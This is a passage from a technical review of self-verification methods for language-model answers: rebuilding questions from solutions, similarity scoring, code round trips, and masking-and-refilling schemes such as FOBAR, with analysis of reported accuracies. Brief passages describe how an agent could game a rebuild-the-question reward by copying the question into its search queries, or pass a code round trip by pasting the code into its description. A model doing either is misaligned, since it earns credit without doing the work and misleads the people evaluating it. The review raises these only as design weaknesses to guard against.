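Comparing meanings lets RCoT catch mistakes that leave all the numbers intact. In one problem, 90 people form groups of 9, and in three-fifths of the groups each member brings back 2 seashells. ChatGPT counted 2 seashells per group and answered 12. The rebuilt problem had all the right numbers but included the condition that "each group brought back 2 seashells". RCoT flagged this condition, and ChatGPT revised its answer to the correct 108.

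The comparison can also reject a wrong solution for an irrelevant reason. One problem describes a series with 11 books and 17 movies, and asks how many more movies than books someone has finished after reading 7 books and watching 21 movies. The intended answer is 14, but ChatGPT counted 17 movies instead of 21 because the series has only 17, and answered 10. RCoT's feedback was that the rebuilt problem described the person as owning the books and movies, and ChatGPT answered 10 again.

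The rebuilt problem can also differ from the original when the solution is correct. A good solution to Rebecca's problem divides 9 eggs by 3 and never mentions the bananas, so the bananas will be missing from the rebuilt problem. This is why the prompt includes an instruction to leave irrelevant conditions off the lists. But deciding what is relevant is part of solving the problem. A model that treated Mia's 9 pencils as irrelevant when solving might leave them off the original list too, and comparing the lists would then not reveal the omission.

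The paper does not report how often RCoT flagged correct solutions, so we can't calculate its false rejection rate. We can't calculate a false acceptance rate from the table either, because RCoT can reject a wrong solution without finding the real reason it is wrong.

### Using a similarity score instead

Later methods often replace the lists of conditions with a single similarity score. An embedding model turns each question into a list of numbers, or vector, so that texts with similar meanings have vectors pointing in similar directions. The cosine of the angle between two vectors measures how well the questions match, and a cosine of 1 means the vectors point in the same direction.

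This comparison takes little compute but is insensitive to small changes that matter in mathematics, such as "stacks of 8" becoming "stacks of 5". Xue and colleagues measured the similarity between original and rebuilt problems and found averages of 0.937 on SVAMP and 0.940 on SingleEq, although ChatGPT solved 76.7% of the first set and 90.3% of the second. They found that similarity generally rose with accuracy, but averages over different datasets can't show whether the score separates right solutions from wrong ones.

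Kim and Yoon (2025), in *CCQA*, tested that more directly on eight small models with up to 3 billion parameters. Each model wrote five solutions, and if at least three gave the same answer, the procedure kept it. Otherwise, it rebuilt the question from each solution and chose the solution whose question was closest to the original. The measure of closeness weighted cosine similarity at 60% and overlap in wording at 40%.

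On GSM8K, accuracy rose from 69.31% to 69.60% for Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters and from 35.78% to 39.20% for the version with 1 billion. On average across the models, 36% of GSM8K questions had no majority answer, and on these the method raised accuracy from 19.15% to 22.11%. So rebuilding the problem provided some information where voting provided little, but most of these questions still got a wrong answer.

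The biggest gain was 11 points, on the 6% of StrategyQA questions that had no majority. StrategyQA asks yes-or-no questions, so five usable answers would always produce a majority. Some samples for these questions must therefore have lacked a usable answer, and the gain may partly come from selecting a solution that had one.

The small models also could not rebuild questions reliably, so Kim and Yoon trained Flan-T5, another small model, to do this using questions and solutions from several datasets, including GSM8K. Their method is therefore not strictly self-verification, and its results depend on suitable training data.

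### Rebuilding questions from factual answers

The same idea can help detect hallucinations, which are fluent but false statements. In *InterrogateLLM*, Yehuda, Malkiel and colleagues (2024) asked models for the casts of films, the authors and publication years of books, and the capitals of countries. The prompt began with several example questions and answers. To check an answer, they put each example's answer before its question, added the new answer at the end, and had a model supply the missing question.

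They repeated this five times at rising temperatures and averaged the cosine similarities to the original. An average below 0.91 marked the answer as a hallucination. (One sentence in the paper states this rule backwards, but the algorithm has it right.)

The paper's headline result is a balanced accuracy of 81% on film casts generated by Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, using three models to rebuild the questions. When Llama 2 checked its own answers, it reached 75% on films, 71% on books and 96% on capitals.

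The main comparison was with SelfCheckGPT, which samples more answers to the same question and has a model judge whether they support the first one. SelfCheckGPT scored 63%, 71% and 93% on the same answers. In seven of the eight tests in which the answering model made mistakes, having that same model rebuild the question gave higher balanced accuracy than SelfCheckGPT. Yehuda and colleagues observed that fresh answers often repeated the original hallucination, so SelfCheckGPT counted them as support. Working back from the answer to the question can avoid this repetition. The experiments did not test asking a model directly whether the answer was correct.

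Rebuilding the question from the answer can miss a mistake when the model makes related errors in both directions. Yehuda and colleagues found cases in which the model invented an answer and then recovered the original question from it, as if the false association worked both ways. A cast list with one wrong actor also led back to the right film, so a mostly correct answer could pass the check.

A correct answer can also fail this check if it fits many questions. "Canberra" points fairly clearly to a question about Australia's capital, but "1945" could answer thousands of questions. It can be just as hard to tell from code what the user asked for. *CHORD* (2026) used InterrogateLLM as a baseline on programming and agent tasks, but changed the prompt to ask for the user's objective instead of the exact question.

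A rebuilt question can be more useful for judging whether an answer addresses the user's question at all. *Ragas* (Es, James and colleagues, 2023) evaluates systems that retrieve documents and use them to write answers. To score an answer's relevance, it generates several questions from the answer and averages their cosine similarities to the original question. By design, the score doesn't measure factual accuracy. "Mia has 60 pencils left" would score well whether or not 60 is correct, because it clearly says how many pencils are left.

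Rebuilding the problem worked better for this purpose than asking a model directly. People compared ordinary answers about 50 Wikipedia pages with deliberately incomplete ones, and the relevance score matched their preference 78% of the time. ChatGPT's judgments matched it 52% of the time when it rated each answer from 0 to 10, and 40% when it chose between the two. The test was small and used a 2023 model. *ARES* (2023) later reported that judges trained for the task were 14.4 points more accurate than Ragas at assessing answer relevance. Ragas-style scoring is still used, for example in *ragR* (2026), an R package.

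### Preventing the question from leaking through

Rebuilding the question from the answer does not help expose a mistake if the answer repeats the question. For example, an answer that begins "The cast of the 1995 film Jumanji was" reveals the question even if the names that follow are wrong.

An, Yuan and colleagues (2026) faced this problem in *Cycle-Consistent Search*, a method for training agents to search for information. It rewards an agent when another model can rebuild the user's question from the agent's search record. An agent could earn that reward by copying the question into a search query, even if the search found nothing useful. To prevent this, they hid the agent's final answer and replaced names in its queries with labels such as "location", but left the search results visible.

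They trained Qwen2.5-7B with different versions of the reward and measured its average accuracy on seven question-answering benchmarks:

| What the rebuilding model could see | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|
| Queries, results and final answer | 56.1% |
| Queries and results | 54.5% |
| Results only | 58.4% |
| Queries with names masked, and results | 60.6% |

The last version also beat training with a reward from a model grading against a rubric (58.0%) and roughly matched training with the correct answers (60.1%). The result supports using rebuilding to measure whether a search gathered the right evidence, but it doesn't show that rebuilding can verify an answer, because the best version removes the answer before the check begins.

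### Round trips through code

Programs allow a stricter comparison, because we can run them. In *Unsupervised Evaluation of Code LLMs with Round-Trip Correctness*, Allamanis, Panthaplackel and Yin (2024) had a model describe a piece of code in at most 128 characters. They then removed the code, and the same model rewrote it from the description and the surrounding file. The round trip succeeded if the new code passed the original's unit tests, which are small programs that check how code behaves.

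Across seven models, the success rate correlated at 0.96 with the usual measure of programming ability on HumanEval, a set of short Python tasks, so it is a good way to rate a model without people writing task descriptions. However, the unit tests provide an outside source of truth and the score describes the model over many tasks, so this is not self-verification.

To test whether the descriptions helped, the researchers also replaced them with a comment that said only to implement the code. DeepSeekCoder's success rate fell from 40.2% to 9.8%, so its descriptions contained useful information. PaLM 2-S's rate went from 8.3% to 8.5%, which means that its few successful round trips did not depend on the descriptions. A similar control could be used when rebuilding word problems, because a model that remembers a benchmark problem might restore from memory a condition that the solution left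 out.

A model could also succeed without understanding the code. Allamanis and colleagues point out that it could put the original code in its description and then copy it back. *Compact Documentation for Coding Agents* (2026), which gives the description to a separate model, checked its benchmark for verbatim copies of the original code and found none.

Round trips can also fail when the original was correct. *Can LLMs Compress (and Decompress)?* (2026) reports that code models lose information and invent details when they try to recover a program's input, even after further training or self-reflection. *The Communication Bottleneck* (2026) tests the two halves of the trip separately by having one model put a formal expression into prose and a different model recover it. Models' skill at recovering expressions closely tracked their general benchmark scores, but their skill at putting expressions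 into prose tracked those scores less closely. A failed match may therefore come from unclear writing or poor reading, so a verifier that treats every failure as a mistake in the solution will reject correct answers.

*Code Comprehension then Auditing for Unsupervised LLM Evaluation* (Patel, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses only half of the round trip. A model describes what a program does, and a second prompt compares that description with the task without showing the code. This resembles comparing a rebuilt problem with the original, except that the model writing the description seems to know the task, since it mentions "the problem description" in the paper's example. This gives details of the task another way to leak into the description.

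They compared this method with asking GPT-4o-mini directly whether the code was correct. They report accuracy and F1, a score that combines precision with the share of correct programs accepted. Their tests contain equal numbers of correct and incorrect programs, so we can estimate acceptance rates from those scores. For each dataset, the table shows results for the level of detail in the descriptions that scored best. APPS is a collection of programming problems, many from competitions.

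| Dataset and method | Accuracy | Correct programs accepted | Wrong programs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval in C++, direct question | 54.1% | 10% | 2% |
| HumanEval in C++, describe first | 67.4% | 64% | 29% |
| APPS, direct question | 50.9% | 3% | 1% |
| APPS, describe first | 51.2% | 98% | 95% |

On the C++ tasks, describing the code first improved the verdicts, and even the least effective level of detail reached 60.6%. On APPS, F1 rose from 5.5 to 66.7 but accuracy hardly changed, because the model went from rejecting almost every program when asked directly to accepting almost every program when it used the descriptions.

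## How does masking part of the problem and refilling it check an answer?

Masking and refilling tests the final answer, so it can catch arithmetic slips that rebuilding the problem misses. The scheme hides a number in the problem and adds the answer as a known fact. If the answer is right, the model should be able to recover the hidden number.

Mia buys 5 boxes of 12 pencils and gives 9 away, so she has 51 left. The table shows the value the model would calculate for each hidden number from this answer and from the wrong answers 60 and 41, assuming it solves every equation correctly.

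| Hidden number | If 51 are left | If 60 are left | If 41 are left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 boxes | 5 | 5.75 | 4.17 |
| 12 pencils per box | 12 | 13.8 | 10 |
| 9 pencils given away | 9 | 0 | 19 |

The model can recover the original numbers only when given 51 as the answer. It does not see the solution that produced the candidate, so a persuasive but faulty argument can't influence its check. This also means that a solution that reaches 51 by luck will pass.

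The final comparison is simple too, because a program only checks whether two numbers match. Jiang and colleagues consider this an important advantage over RCoT, whose more complicated comparison can introduce mistakes.

### Counting the restored numbers

Weng and colleagues turned the idea into a way of choosing among several answers:

1. The model solves the problem five times, which gives up to five different candidates.
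2. The model rewrites the question and one candidate as a statement. "How many pencils does she have left?" and 51 become "Mia has 51 pencils left."
3. A program replaces one number in the problem with X, adds the statement, and asks for the value of X.
4. The model solves this backward question ten times.
5. The program does the same for every other number in the problem and counts how many of the model's answers match the originals.
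6. The candidate with the most matches wins.

With P attempts at each of R masked numbers, the score of candidate y is

score(y) = Σₚ Σᵣ 1[x(y, r, p) = f(r)],

where f(r) is the original value of number r, and x(y, r, p) is the model's value for it on attempt p, given candidate y. The term 1[…] is 1 if the two values match and 0 if they don't. In Mia's problem P is 10 and R is 3, so a candidate can score at most 30.

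The score sums over several attempts at each number because candidates would often tie with only one. It also sums over different masked numbers because the answer may not depend on a particular number. One of the paper's examples asks how much Dana earned at the weekend, but also mentions the 9 hours she worked on Friday. Given the right answer, the model restored the 9 in none of ten attempts and her 10 hours on Saturday in eight.

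The main experiments used code-davinci-002, an OpenAI model from 2022. The table gives the percentage of problems solved. AddSub, SingleEq and MultiArith are sets of short arithmetic problems. In the last column, the masking score is used only to choose between the two answers with the most votes.

| Dataset | One solution | Chosen by masking | Majority vote | Vote, then masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
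| GSM8K | 60.81 | 65.14 | 78.00 | 78.32 |
| AQuA | 45.30 | 47.95 | 52.01 | 52.25 |
| SVAMP | 75.87 | 76.99 | 86.77 | 86.94 |
| AddSub | 82.78 | 86.33 | 91.64 | 92.03 |
| SingleEq | 91.01 | 93.40 | 96.78 | 96.85 |
| MultiArith | 96.13 | 99.15 | 100.00 | 100.00 |

The paper's headline gain of 4.3 points on GSM8K, about 57 of its 1,319 problems, is measured against a single solution. Majority voting without any check gained 17 points over the same baseline, though part of the difference may come from the number of solutions each method used, since voting usually benefits from more than five. Adding masking to the vote gained another 0.3 points on GSM8K, or about four problems, and at most 0.4 on the other datasets, so voting alone had already achieved most of masking's improvement over a single solution.

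The weaker code-davinci-001 gained even less on GSM8K, rising from 13.84% to 13.92%, or one extra problem. Voting raised the same model to 23.40%, so it was producing right answers that the masking score failed to pick out. Both models have 175 billion parameters, which suggests the check depends on how well a model can do algebra and not only on its size. The weaker model's one large gain was on AQuA, from 18.90% to 27.04%. AQuA questions have five options, so guessing would score about 20%, and the model's single solutions did no better than that.

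Weng and colleagues also used the check to label each candidate as right or wrong. On GSM8K they report a precision of 63.67% and a recall (the share of right candidates accepted) of 77.26%. They conclude that the check eliminates wrong answers accurately but often rejects right ones.

Those figures imply the opposite. Of every 100 correct candidates, about 77 would pass and 23 would fail. For precision to be 63.67%, about 44 wrong candidates would also have to pass, so wrongly accepted answers would outnumber wrongly rejected ones by nearly two to one. Either the conclusion is wrong or the table's two columns are swapped.

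If the candidates were right about as often as a single solution (60.8% of the time), acceptance would multiply the odds that a candidate is right by only 1.1 with the columns as printed, but by 2.2 with the columns exchanged. Even 2.2 is modest, which would help explain why masking so rarely improved on the vote.

### Asking true or false instead

Masking works most naturally with numbers. For other questions, Weng and colleagues used a variant that hides nothing. The model sees the full problem and the statement made from the candidate answer, and decides whether everything is correct, "True or False". The score is the number of "True" verdicts in P attempts:

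score(y) = Σₚ 1[v(y, p) = True],

where v(y, p) is the verdict on attempt p. (The October 2023 version of the paper prints the masking formula and this one under each other's names, but its text and examples make clear which is which.)

This variant is nearly the same as plain prompted verification. The main difference is that the model judges whether a set of statements is consistent rather than whether an answer is correct. Comparing this variant with masking is therefore the closest these experiments come to comparing a structured scheme with plain prompted verification.

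Masking gave better results on the arithmetic problems, and one of the paper's examples suggests why. Tim is making 4 gallons of lemonade, each with 1 cup of lemon juice, plus an extra gallon that is twice as tart. A cup of juice takes 6 lemons, so he needs 24 + 12 = 36 lemons.

Given all of these facts and the correct answer of 36, the model solved the problem again. It worked out 4 × 6 = 24 for the ordinary gallons, then doubled the 24 instead of the 6 for the tart one. That gave 48, so it rejected the correct answer. With the 1 cup hidden, the model had to start from the 36 lemons. It wrote 24X + 12X = 36 and got X = 1.

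Weng and colleagues argue that when a check has no unknown to solve for, the model just solves the problem forwards again, without using the answer it was supposed to test. This is a good argument for masking, because a backward question at least requires different steps from those that produced the answer.

The experiment shows only that masking beat one version of the direct question on one old model, though, and the comparison was uneven. The true/false variant collects ten verdicts per candidate, while masking collects ten answers for each number in the problem, and the average GSM8K problem has 3.8 numbers. The experiment also dates from December 2022, before models had much training in checking answers.

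### Combining matches with votes

FOBAR (forward-backward reasoning), by Jiang and colleagues, uses the same kind of backward question, but it doesn't rewrite the question as a statement, and it keeps the vote counts.

To make a backward question, a program replaces a number in the problem with x, leaves the rest unchanged, and adds a fixed sentence. The problem about Mia would become: "Mia buys 5 boxes of x pencils and gives 9 away. How many pencils does she have left?" The added sentence gives 51 as the answer to this question and asks for the value of x.

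The method uses a template because rewriting can go wrong. In one problem, a class has 50 students. Ten like baking, 5 like basketball, and the rest like either video games or music. Twice as many like music as like basketball, and the question is how many like video games. The answer is 50 − 10 − 5 − 10 = 25.

When a model rewrote this as a statement, it gave the number who like video games as both 25 and twice the number who prefer basketball. Doubling the number who prefer basketball gives 10, so the statement contradicts itself. It also omits the fact about music. The model can't reliably restore the 50 from this statement, even though the candidate answer is correct.

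Each candidate then gets two probabilities. The forward probability is its share of the votes. If M is the number of sampled solutions and V(c) is the number that end in answer c, then

F(c) = V(c)/M.

The backward probability is its share of the matches. If Z(c) is the number of times that candidate c restored a masked number, then

B(c) = (Z(c) + ε)/(Σ Z + kε),

where ΣZ is the total for all candidates, k is the number of different candidates, and ε is a tiny constant, 10⁻⁸, that prevents division by zero. FOBAR combines the two as a weighted geometric mean,

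S(c) = F(c)^α × B(c)^(1−α),

and returns the candidate with the highest S. Setting α to 1 gives ordinary majority voting, and setting it to 0 gives refilling alone. Jiang and colleagues used 0.5, so S is the square root of F × B.

In the main example, the task is to find the smallest of three consecutive odd numbers whose sum is 69. The answer is 21, since 21 + 23 + 25 = 69. Of 40 solutions, 16 gave 21 and 24 gave 23, the middle number, so majority voting returns 23.

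The backward question hides the 69. Told that the smallest number is 21, the model answered x = 69 in all ten attempts. Told that it is 23, the model added 23 + 25 + 27 and answered x = 75 all ten times. The scores are:

| | Answer 21 | Answer 23 |
|---|---|---|
| Votes | 16 of 40 | 24 of 40 |
| Forward probability | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Matches | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Backward probability | about 1 | about 10⁻⁹ |
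| Combined score | √(0.4 × 1) ≈ 0.63 | √(0.6 × 10⁻⁹) ≈ 0.00002 |

So the method selects the minority answer. This problem suits masking because working backward is much easier than solving it. Finding the smallest number takes some algebra, and it is easy to confuse the smallest with the middle one, but working backward only requires counting up in twos and adding.

With α at 0.5, the formula is equivalent to choosing the candidate with the largest product of votes and matches. In the example, the product is 16 × 10 = 160 for 21 and 24 × 0 = 0 for 23, so 21 wins. If six attempts with 23 had restored the 69, its product would have been 24 × 6 = 144, still too low to win, but seven would have raised it to 168, enough to beat 21.

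A candidate answer with no matches almost never wins, however many votes it has. For example, an answer with 39 votes and no matches loses to one with a single vote and a single match. This is reasonable if the model had many attempts to restore a number, but if it happens to restore nothing from a correct answer, a chance match for another answer can overturn an almost unanimous vote.

Votes can also correct the backward check. In another of the paper's examples, Joan finds 15 dimes in her jacket and 4 in her shorts, and the question is how much money she found. The expected answer is 1.9, in dollars, but some solutions gave 190. Refilling scored 190 slightly higher, by 0.57 to 0.43, which is unsurprising because 190 cents is the same amount of money and leads back to the same number of dimes. The vote favoured 1.9 by 0.7 to 0.3, and combining the two scores selected 1.9.

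### Two methods on the same problems

Jiang and colleagues ran both methods on six sets of math problems with three OpenAI models. They sampled 40 solutions per problem from text-davinci-003 and 10 each from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and had the models attempt each backward question eight times. They tested each model with two prompts, one with ordinary worked examples and one with examples that contain more steps.

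The table gives accuracy averaged over the six datasets. Weng's method here means re-ranking the two answers with the most votes. "Refilling alone" is FOBAR with α set to 0, so it uses the fixed template but not the vote counts.

| Model and examples | One solution | Majority vote | Weng's method | Refilling alone | FOBAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-003, ordinary | 76.6% | 81.4% | 75.8% | 82.1% | 83.5% |
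| text-davinci-003, longer | 78.7% | 83.2% | 78.3% | 81.3% | 85.0% |
| GPT-3.5, ordinary | 82.7% | 85.5% | 83.2% | 86.2% | 86.6% |
| GPT-3.5, longer | 83.6% | 86.0% | 83.1% | 86.3% | 87.0% |
| GPT-4, ordinary | 90.6% | 91.1% | 90.7% | 91.2% | 91.4% |
| GPT-4, longer | 90.8% | 91.6% | 91.5% | 91.8% | 91.9% |

Weng's method had a lower average score than the majority vote in all six settings, and a lower one than a single solution in three. Some losses were large. On AQuA, with text-davinci-003 and ordinary examples, the majority vote scored 55.1%, compared with 37.4% for the re-ranked answers. On GSM8K, re-ranking lowered the same model's accuracy from 67.9% to 59.8%.

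This is hard to reconcile with the original paper, in which re-ranking the vote's top two answers never lowered accuracy on any dataset. The rerun used different models and may not have reproduced every detail of the prompts. At the very least, the method seems fragile. Re-ranking raised accuracy by 0.3 points in one implementation and lowered it by eight in another, so it needs testing before it is added to a vote.

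FOBAR had a higher average accuracy than the vote in every setting. Its lead was between 1.0 and 2.1 points on the two weaker models, but only 0.3 on GPT-4 with either prompt. On GSM8K, GPT-4 with ordinary examples improved from 94.8% to 95.4%, a gain of about eight problems. To save money, Jiang and colleagues did not repeat the experiments with different random samples, so a difference that small could easily be chance. GPT-4 was also close to the maximum score on several of these datasets, so these results don't show whether refilling would help a strong model on harder problems.

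The results also vary by dataset. With GPT-3.5 and ordinary examples, FOBAR gained 3.2 points on GSM8K and 2.5 on SVAMP but lost 1.2 on AddSub. On AQuA, it had the same accuracy as the vote in five of the six settings.

### How many failures did it rescue?

For GPT-3.5 with the longer examples, majority voting failed on 505 problems, and in 211 of these no solution reached the right answer. A better verifier could have corrected the other 294. The table shows how many correctable failures remained with FOBAR.

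| Dataset | Rescuable failures with voting | Rescuable failures with FOBAR |
|---|---|---|
| SVAMP | 93 | 58 |
| GSM8K | 119 | 106 |
| AQuA | 42 | 42 |
| AddSub | 19 | 18 |
| SingleEq | 14 | 15 |
| MultiArith | 7 | 1 |
| Total | 294 | 240 |

FOBAR reduced the total number of failures by a net 54, or 18%. It must have corrected somewhat more than 54 problems, because it also got some wrong that the vote had got right, as the increase in failures on SingleEq shows. The short word problems of SVAMP account for 35 of the 54. GSM8K had the most failures, and FOBAR removed only about one in nine of them.

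In 240 problems, therefore, the right answer was among the candidates but wasn't chosen, even after the model had tried to work back from each one. Sampling more wouldn't have helped much, because accuracy levelled off quickly as Jiang and colleagues increased the number of solutions or the number of attempts at each backward question. Five or fewer solutions, or four or fewer attempts, were clearly too few, however. Accuracy was also stable over a wide range of α, which weights the two probabilities, and an ordinary average of them did about as well as the geometric mean.

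Refilling also slightly improved accuracy when combined with the step-by-step format of Ling and colleagues, in which the solver lists the facts that each step depends on. With GPT-3.5, most of the gain on AQuA came from the format, which by itself raised accuracy from 63.0% to 70.3%. Refilling then raised it to 71.7%. On GSM8K, refilling raised accuracy from 87.1% to 87.9%.

### Why did one version work better?

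In both methods, the model restores hidden numbers, and in the rerun it made the same number of attempts with each. Jiang and colleagues attribute FOBAR's advantage to the template and to combining the matches with the votes. Their results allow a rough estimate of how much each contributes, because refilling alone uses the template but not the votes.

With GPT-3.5 and ordinary examples, Weng's method averaged 83.2%, refilling alone 86.2%, and FOBAR, which combines refilling with vote counts, 86.6%. Adding the votes therefore contributed 0.4 points of FOBAR's 3.4-point gain over Weng's method, and the other changes contributed 3.0. The split was similar with the longer examples, where the votes added 0.7 points and the other changes 3.2. With text-davinci-003 and the longer examples, the votes added more, at 3.7 points against 3.0 for the other changes, and refilling alone did worse than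 voting.

The template may explain the rest, but no experiment changed only the template. Weng's method also considered just the two leading answers, while refilling alone considered all of them. If anything, that restriction should have helped, since it discards answers with little support. The class of 50 students shows that rewriting can ruin a backward question, but one example isn't enough to estimate how often it does. A simple experiment could settle this by giving both methods the same candidates and worked examples, and changing only how the question presents the answer.

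Vote counts help because votes and matches come from different tasks, so each contains some information that the other lacks. A method that uses only matches treats an answer with one vote the same as an answer with 24, even though the system already has the vote counts. Combining votes and matches beat using either alone in all six settings. Refilling alone beat voting in five of the six, but by at most 0.7 points, so neither source of evidence is much stronger than the other.

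### How well can models work backwards?

Masking and refilling depends on the model restoring hidden numbers when the candidate answer is right and failing when it is wrong. Jiang and colleagues found that right candidates led to the correct number about twice as often as wrong ones, so one match only about doubles the odds that a candidate is right. As with direct verdicts, repeated attempts don't correct a consistent misreading.

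Sometimes a correct candidate loses matches because the model makes a simple mistake in the backward solution. In one example from Weng and colleagues, four people have X dozen cards each and 432 cards in all. The model divided 432 by 4 and answered 108, but didn't divide by 12 to get the number of dozens, which was 9. In another, four students scored 251 points in total, and Yuri's score was X points more than half of Naomi's. The model treated X as Yuri's whole score and also made a subtraction error.

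Working backwards may also be harder for a language model than working forwards. Researchers have described a "reversal curse", in which a model that learned "A is B" from its training data can't use the fact that B is A. Guo, You and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Reversal Mathematical Reasoning Ability for Large Language Models*, built reversed versions of the GSM8K and MathQA datasets and found that models struggled with those problems too. Ranaldi and Pucci (2025), in *Exploring Backward Reasoning in Large Language Models*, also treat backward reasoning as a limitation, but improved it by telling models to reconsider the problem's structure before answering.

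That weakens the idea that checking is easier than solving. The idea holds for the three odd numbers, where the backward question is an addition, but not for the four students. There, the forward problem is to find the fourth student's score by subtracting the other three from 251, and finding X takes about as much arithmetic. Masking will help most when the hidden number is easier to find than the answer was, but a scheme that masks every number in turn cannot choose those cases.

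### Hiding words instead of numbers

Math problems suit this check because they contain definite values and their operations usually have inverses. Jiang and colleagues tried to extend it to a task in which the model joins the last letters of several words, so "Whitney Erika Tj Benito" becomes "yajo".

A whole name can't be worked out from its last letter, so the backward question offers a choice. It hides "Erika", supplies a candidate answer, and asks whether the missing word is "Erika" or "Dqhjz", which replaces each letter of the name with the one before it in the alphabet. If the candidate's second letter is "a", the model should choose "Erika".

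"Dqhjz" does not look like a name, so a model could choose "Erika" without using the candidate answer. Right and wrong answers would then pass equally often. A real name with a different last letter would make a better test. With ordinary examples, FOBAR raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from the vote's 81.4% to 82.6%, a gain of six questions out of 500. On a set of 369 questions about dates, accuracy rose from 65.6% to 66.4%, or about three questions.

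Answers to questions about everyday knowledge are even harder to check. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of such knowledge, Weng and colleagues gained 0.4 percentage points over a single solution, or about five of 1,221 questions. Jiang and colleagues left CommonsenseQA and StrategyQA for later work because it is difficult to identify which words in such questions are informative enough to hide.

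## What if a correct answer cannot restore the masked part?

A restored condition is evidence for an answer only if right answers restore it more often than wrong ones do. Let r be the chance that the model restores it when given a right answer, and w the chance when given a wrong one. A match multiplies the odds that the answer is right by r/w, just as an accepting verdict multiplies them by a/f. A failed match changes them to

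odds after a failure = odds before × (1 − r)/(1 − w).

In the tests by Jiang and colleagues, r/w was about 2, so one match roughly doubles the odds that an answer is right. This raises a 50% chance of being right to about 67%, and a 20% chance to about 33%.

The effect of a failure depends on the values of r and w, not just their ratio. With r = 0.8 and w = 0.4, a failure lowers a 50% chance that the answer is correct to 25%. With r = 0.4 and w = 0.2, the chance falls only to 43%. So if a model is bad at working backwards, a failed match is weak evidence against the answer.

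Repeating a backward question adds less evidence than independent attempts would, because every attempt uses the same model, candidate and wording. Suppose an attempt restores the masked number 80% of the time when the candidate is right and 40% of the time when it is wrong, so that one match doubles the odds that the candidate is right. If FOBAR's eight attempts were independent, eight matches would turn even odds into 256 to 1. But if the model always restores the number for some candidates and never for the others, eight matches only double the odds, as one match does. Real attempts vary more than this, but not always by much. In the problem about three odd numbers, all ten attempts agreed for each candidate.

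### Problems that break the check

In the problem about Dana's weekend pay, the right answer can't restore the 9 hours she worked on Friday. If a scheme rejects an answer after one failed match, it would reject the right answer whenever it hid Friday's hours.

Jiang and colleagues argue that irrelevant numbers do little harm when a scheme compares candidates, because the match counts depend mainly on the other numbers. That is true if the wrong answers also ignore Friday. But an answer that mistakenly includes Friday's pay depends on the 9 hours, so the model may be able to recover them from it. For that number, w is higher than r, and a match is evidence against the answer.

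A masked number can also be obvious from the rest of the problem, without the answer. *Fill in the Blank* (Deb, Oza and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a man who cuts a board into an unknown number of pieces. The problem then mentions "the longer piece" and "the shorter piece", so there must be two. Right and wrong answers both lead to 2, so a match doesn't show that the answer is correct.

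They examined 50 GSM8K blanks that their strongest method had filled incorrectly. Ten were obvious in this way, and none were irrelevant to the answer. Irrelevant blanks ought to show up among the failures, so they are probably rare in GSM8K.

A correct answer may also contain too little information to restore the masked part. If 130 pupils travel in buses that hold 40 each, they need 130/40 = 3.25, so 4 buses. But 4 buses would suit any number of pupils from 121 to 160, and a model working backwards might well get 160. The unrounded answer, 3.25, is wrong but restores the 130 exactly. Hiding the 40 instead doesn't help, because any bus size from 33 to 43 seats also gives 4 buses.

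Programs have the same problem, because different inputs often produce the same output. Liu, Ghazanfari and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Code Reasoning Abilities of Large Language Models Under Real-World Settings*, gave models a program and its output and asked for the input. One program printed 80 for the input "80 970". Four models answered "54 3", which also makes it print 80. Liu and colleagues ran the programs to find such answers and counted them as correct. Models gave more of these alternative answers when set to reason longer, so a check that requires the original input could penalize better reasoning.

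A word problem has no program to run. The scheme could accept any number that fits the candidate answer, but then wrong answers would pass too. The wrong answer of five buses, for example, leads back to 200 pupils, and 200 pupils do need five buses. The scheme would have to check whether the original 130 pupils need five buses, which means solving the original problem again.

The last kind of failure occurs when the model misreads the problem. A shirt costs 20 after a 20% discount, and the question asks for its original price. The right answer is 25, but a model that adds back 20% of the sale price gets 24. The table shows what the model would restore if it made the same mistake when working backwards.

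| Hidden number | 24, correct reasoning | 24, same misreading | 25, same misreading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sale price of 20 | 19.20 | 20 | 20.83 |
| Discount of 20% | 16.7% | 20% | 25% |

Under the misreading, the wrong answer, 24, passes the check whichever of the two numbers the scheme hides, and the right answer fails both times. Masking more numbers would therefore only make the wrong answer look better.

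However, a model that misreads a problem when solving it doesn't always repeat the mistake when working backwards. *Large Language Models Can Self-Correct with Key Condition Verification* (Wu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) describes a man who spends 3,500 rupees a month and saves 12.5% of his income. The model added 12.5% to his spending and gave his income as 3,937.50, the same mistake as with the shirt. Working backwards, it correctly subtracted 12.5% of that income and got spending of 3,445.31 instead of 3,500, so the check caught the error.

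### How well do models reason backwards?

Even when the right answer determines the hidden number, the model may fail to find it. Deb and colleagues measured r directly by giving models the right answer and asking them to fill the blank. GPT-4 solved 92.8% of GSM8K problems forwards but filled only 38.6% of the blanks. GPT-3.5 solved 58.4% and filled 10.8%.

Much of this weakness came from the prompt. GPT-3.5 filled 36.1% of the blanks after rewriting the problem to include the answer and ask for x, and 48.7% when it also wrote a program that passed the equations to a solver.

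Checking in the forward direction was easier. Deb and colleagues put a number into the blank and asked GPT-3.5 whether the known answer followed. It accepted 75.9% of the right numbers and 7.4% of the wrong ones, a ratio of about 10. But each wrong number was between two and ten times the right one, so the wrong numbers were easier to reject than plausible mistakes would have been.

Newer models are nearly as accurate on reversed versions of simple problems as on the originals. In *ReverseMath*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested 20 open models on both versions. On reversed GSM8K problems, the nine models trained to reason scored within about four percentage points of their original accuracy, while the older Llama 3.1 8B fell from 52.1% to 41.4%.

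On AIME 2024, all nine reasoning models did worse on the reversed problems. The largest DeepSeek model's score fell from 56.8% to 37.5%. There were only 28 reversed problems, and a limit of 8,192 tokens may have cut some solutions short, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

Some models without this training did better on reversed competition problems than on the originals. Gemma 3 with 12 billion parameters scored 14.3% on AIME 2025 and 46.4% on the reversed version. Perhaps the numbers in a problem are easier to guess than its answer. If so, the model could often guess them from a wrong answer too, and w would rise along with r.

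*ReverseMath* is also a favourable test. A Gemini model rewrote each problem, and the researchers kept only versions that had a single solution and didn't reveal the hidden number. A scheme that checks answers of unknown correctness can't filter its questions this way, because the filter requires the correct answer.

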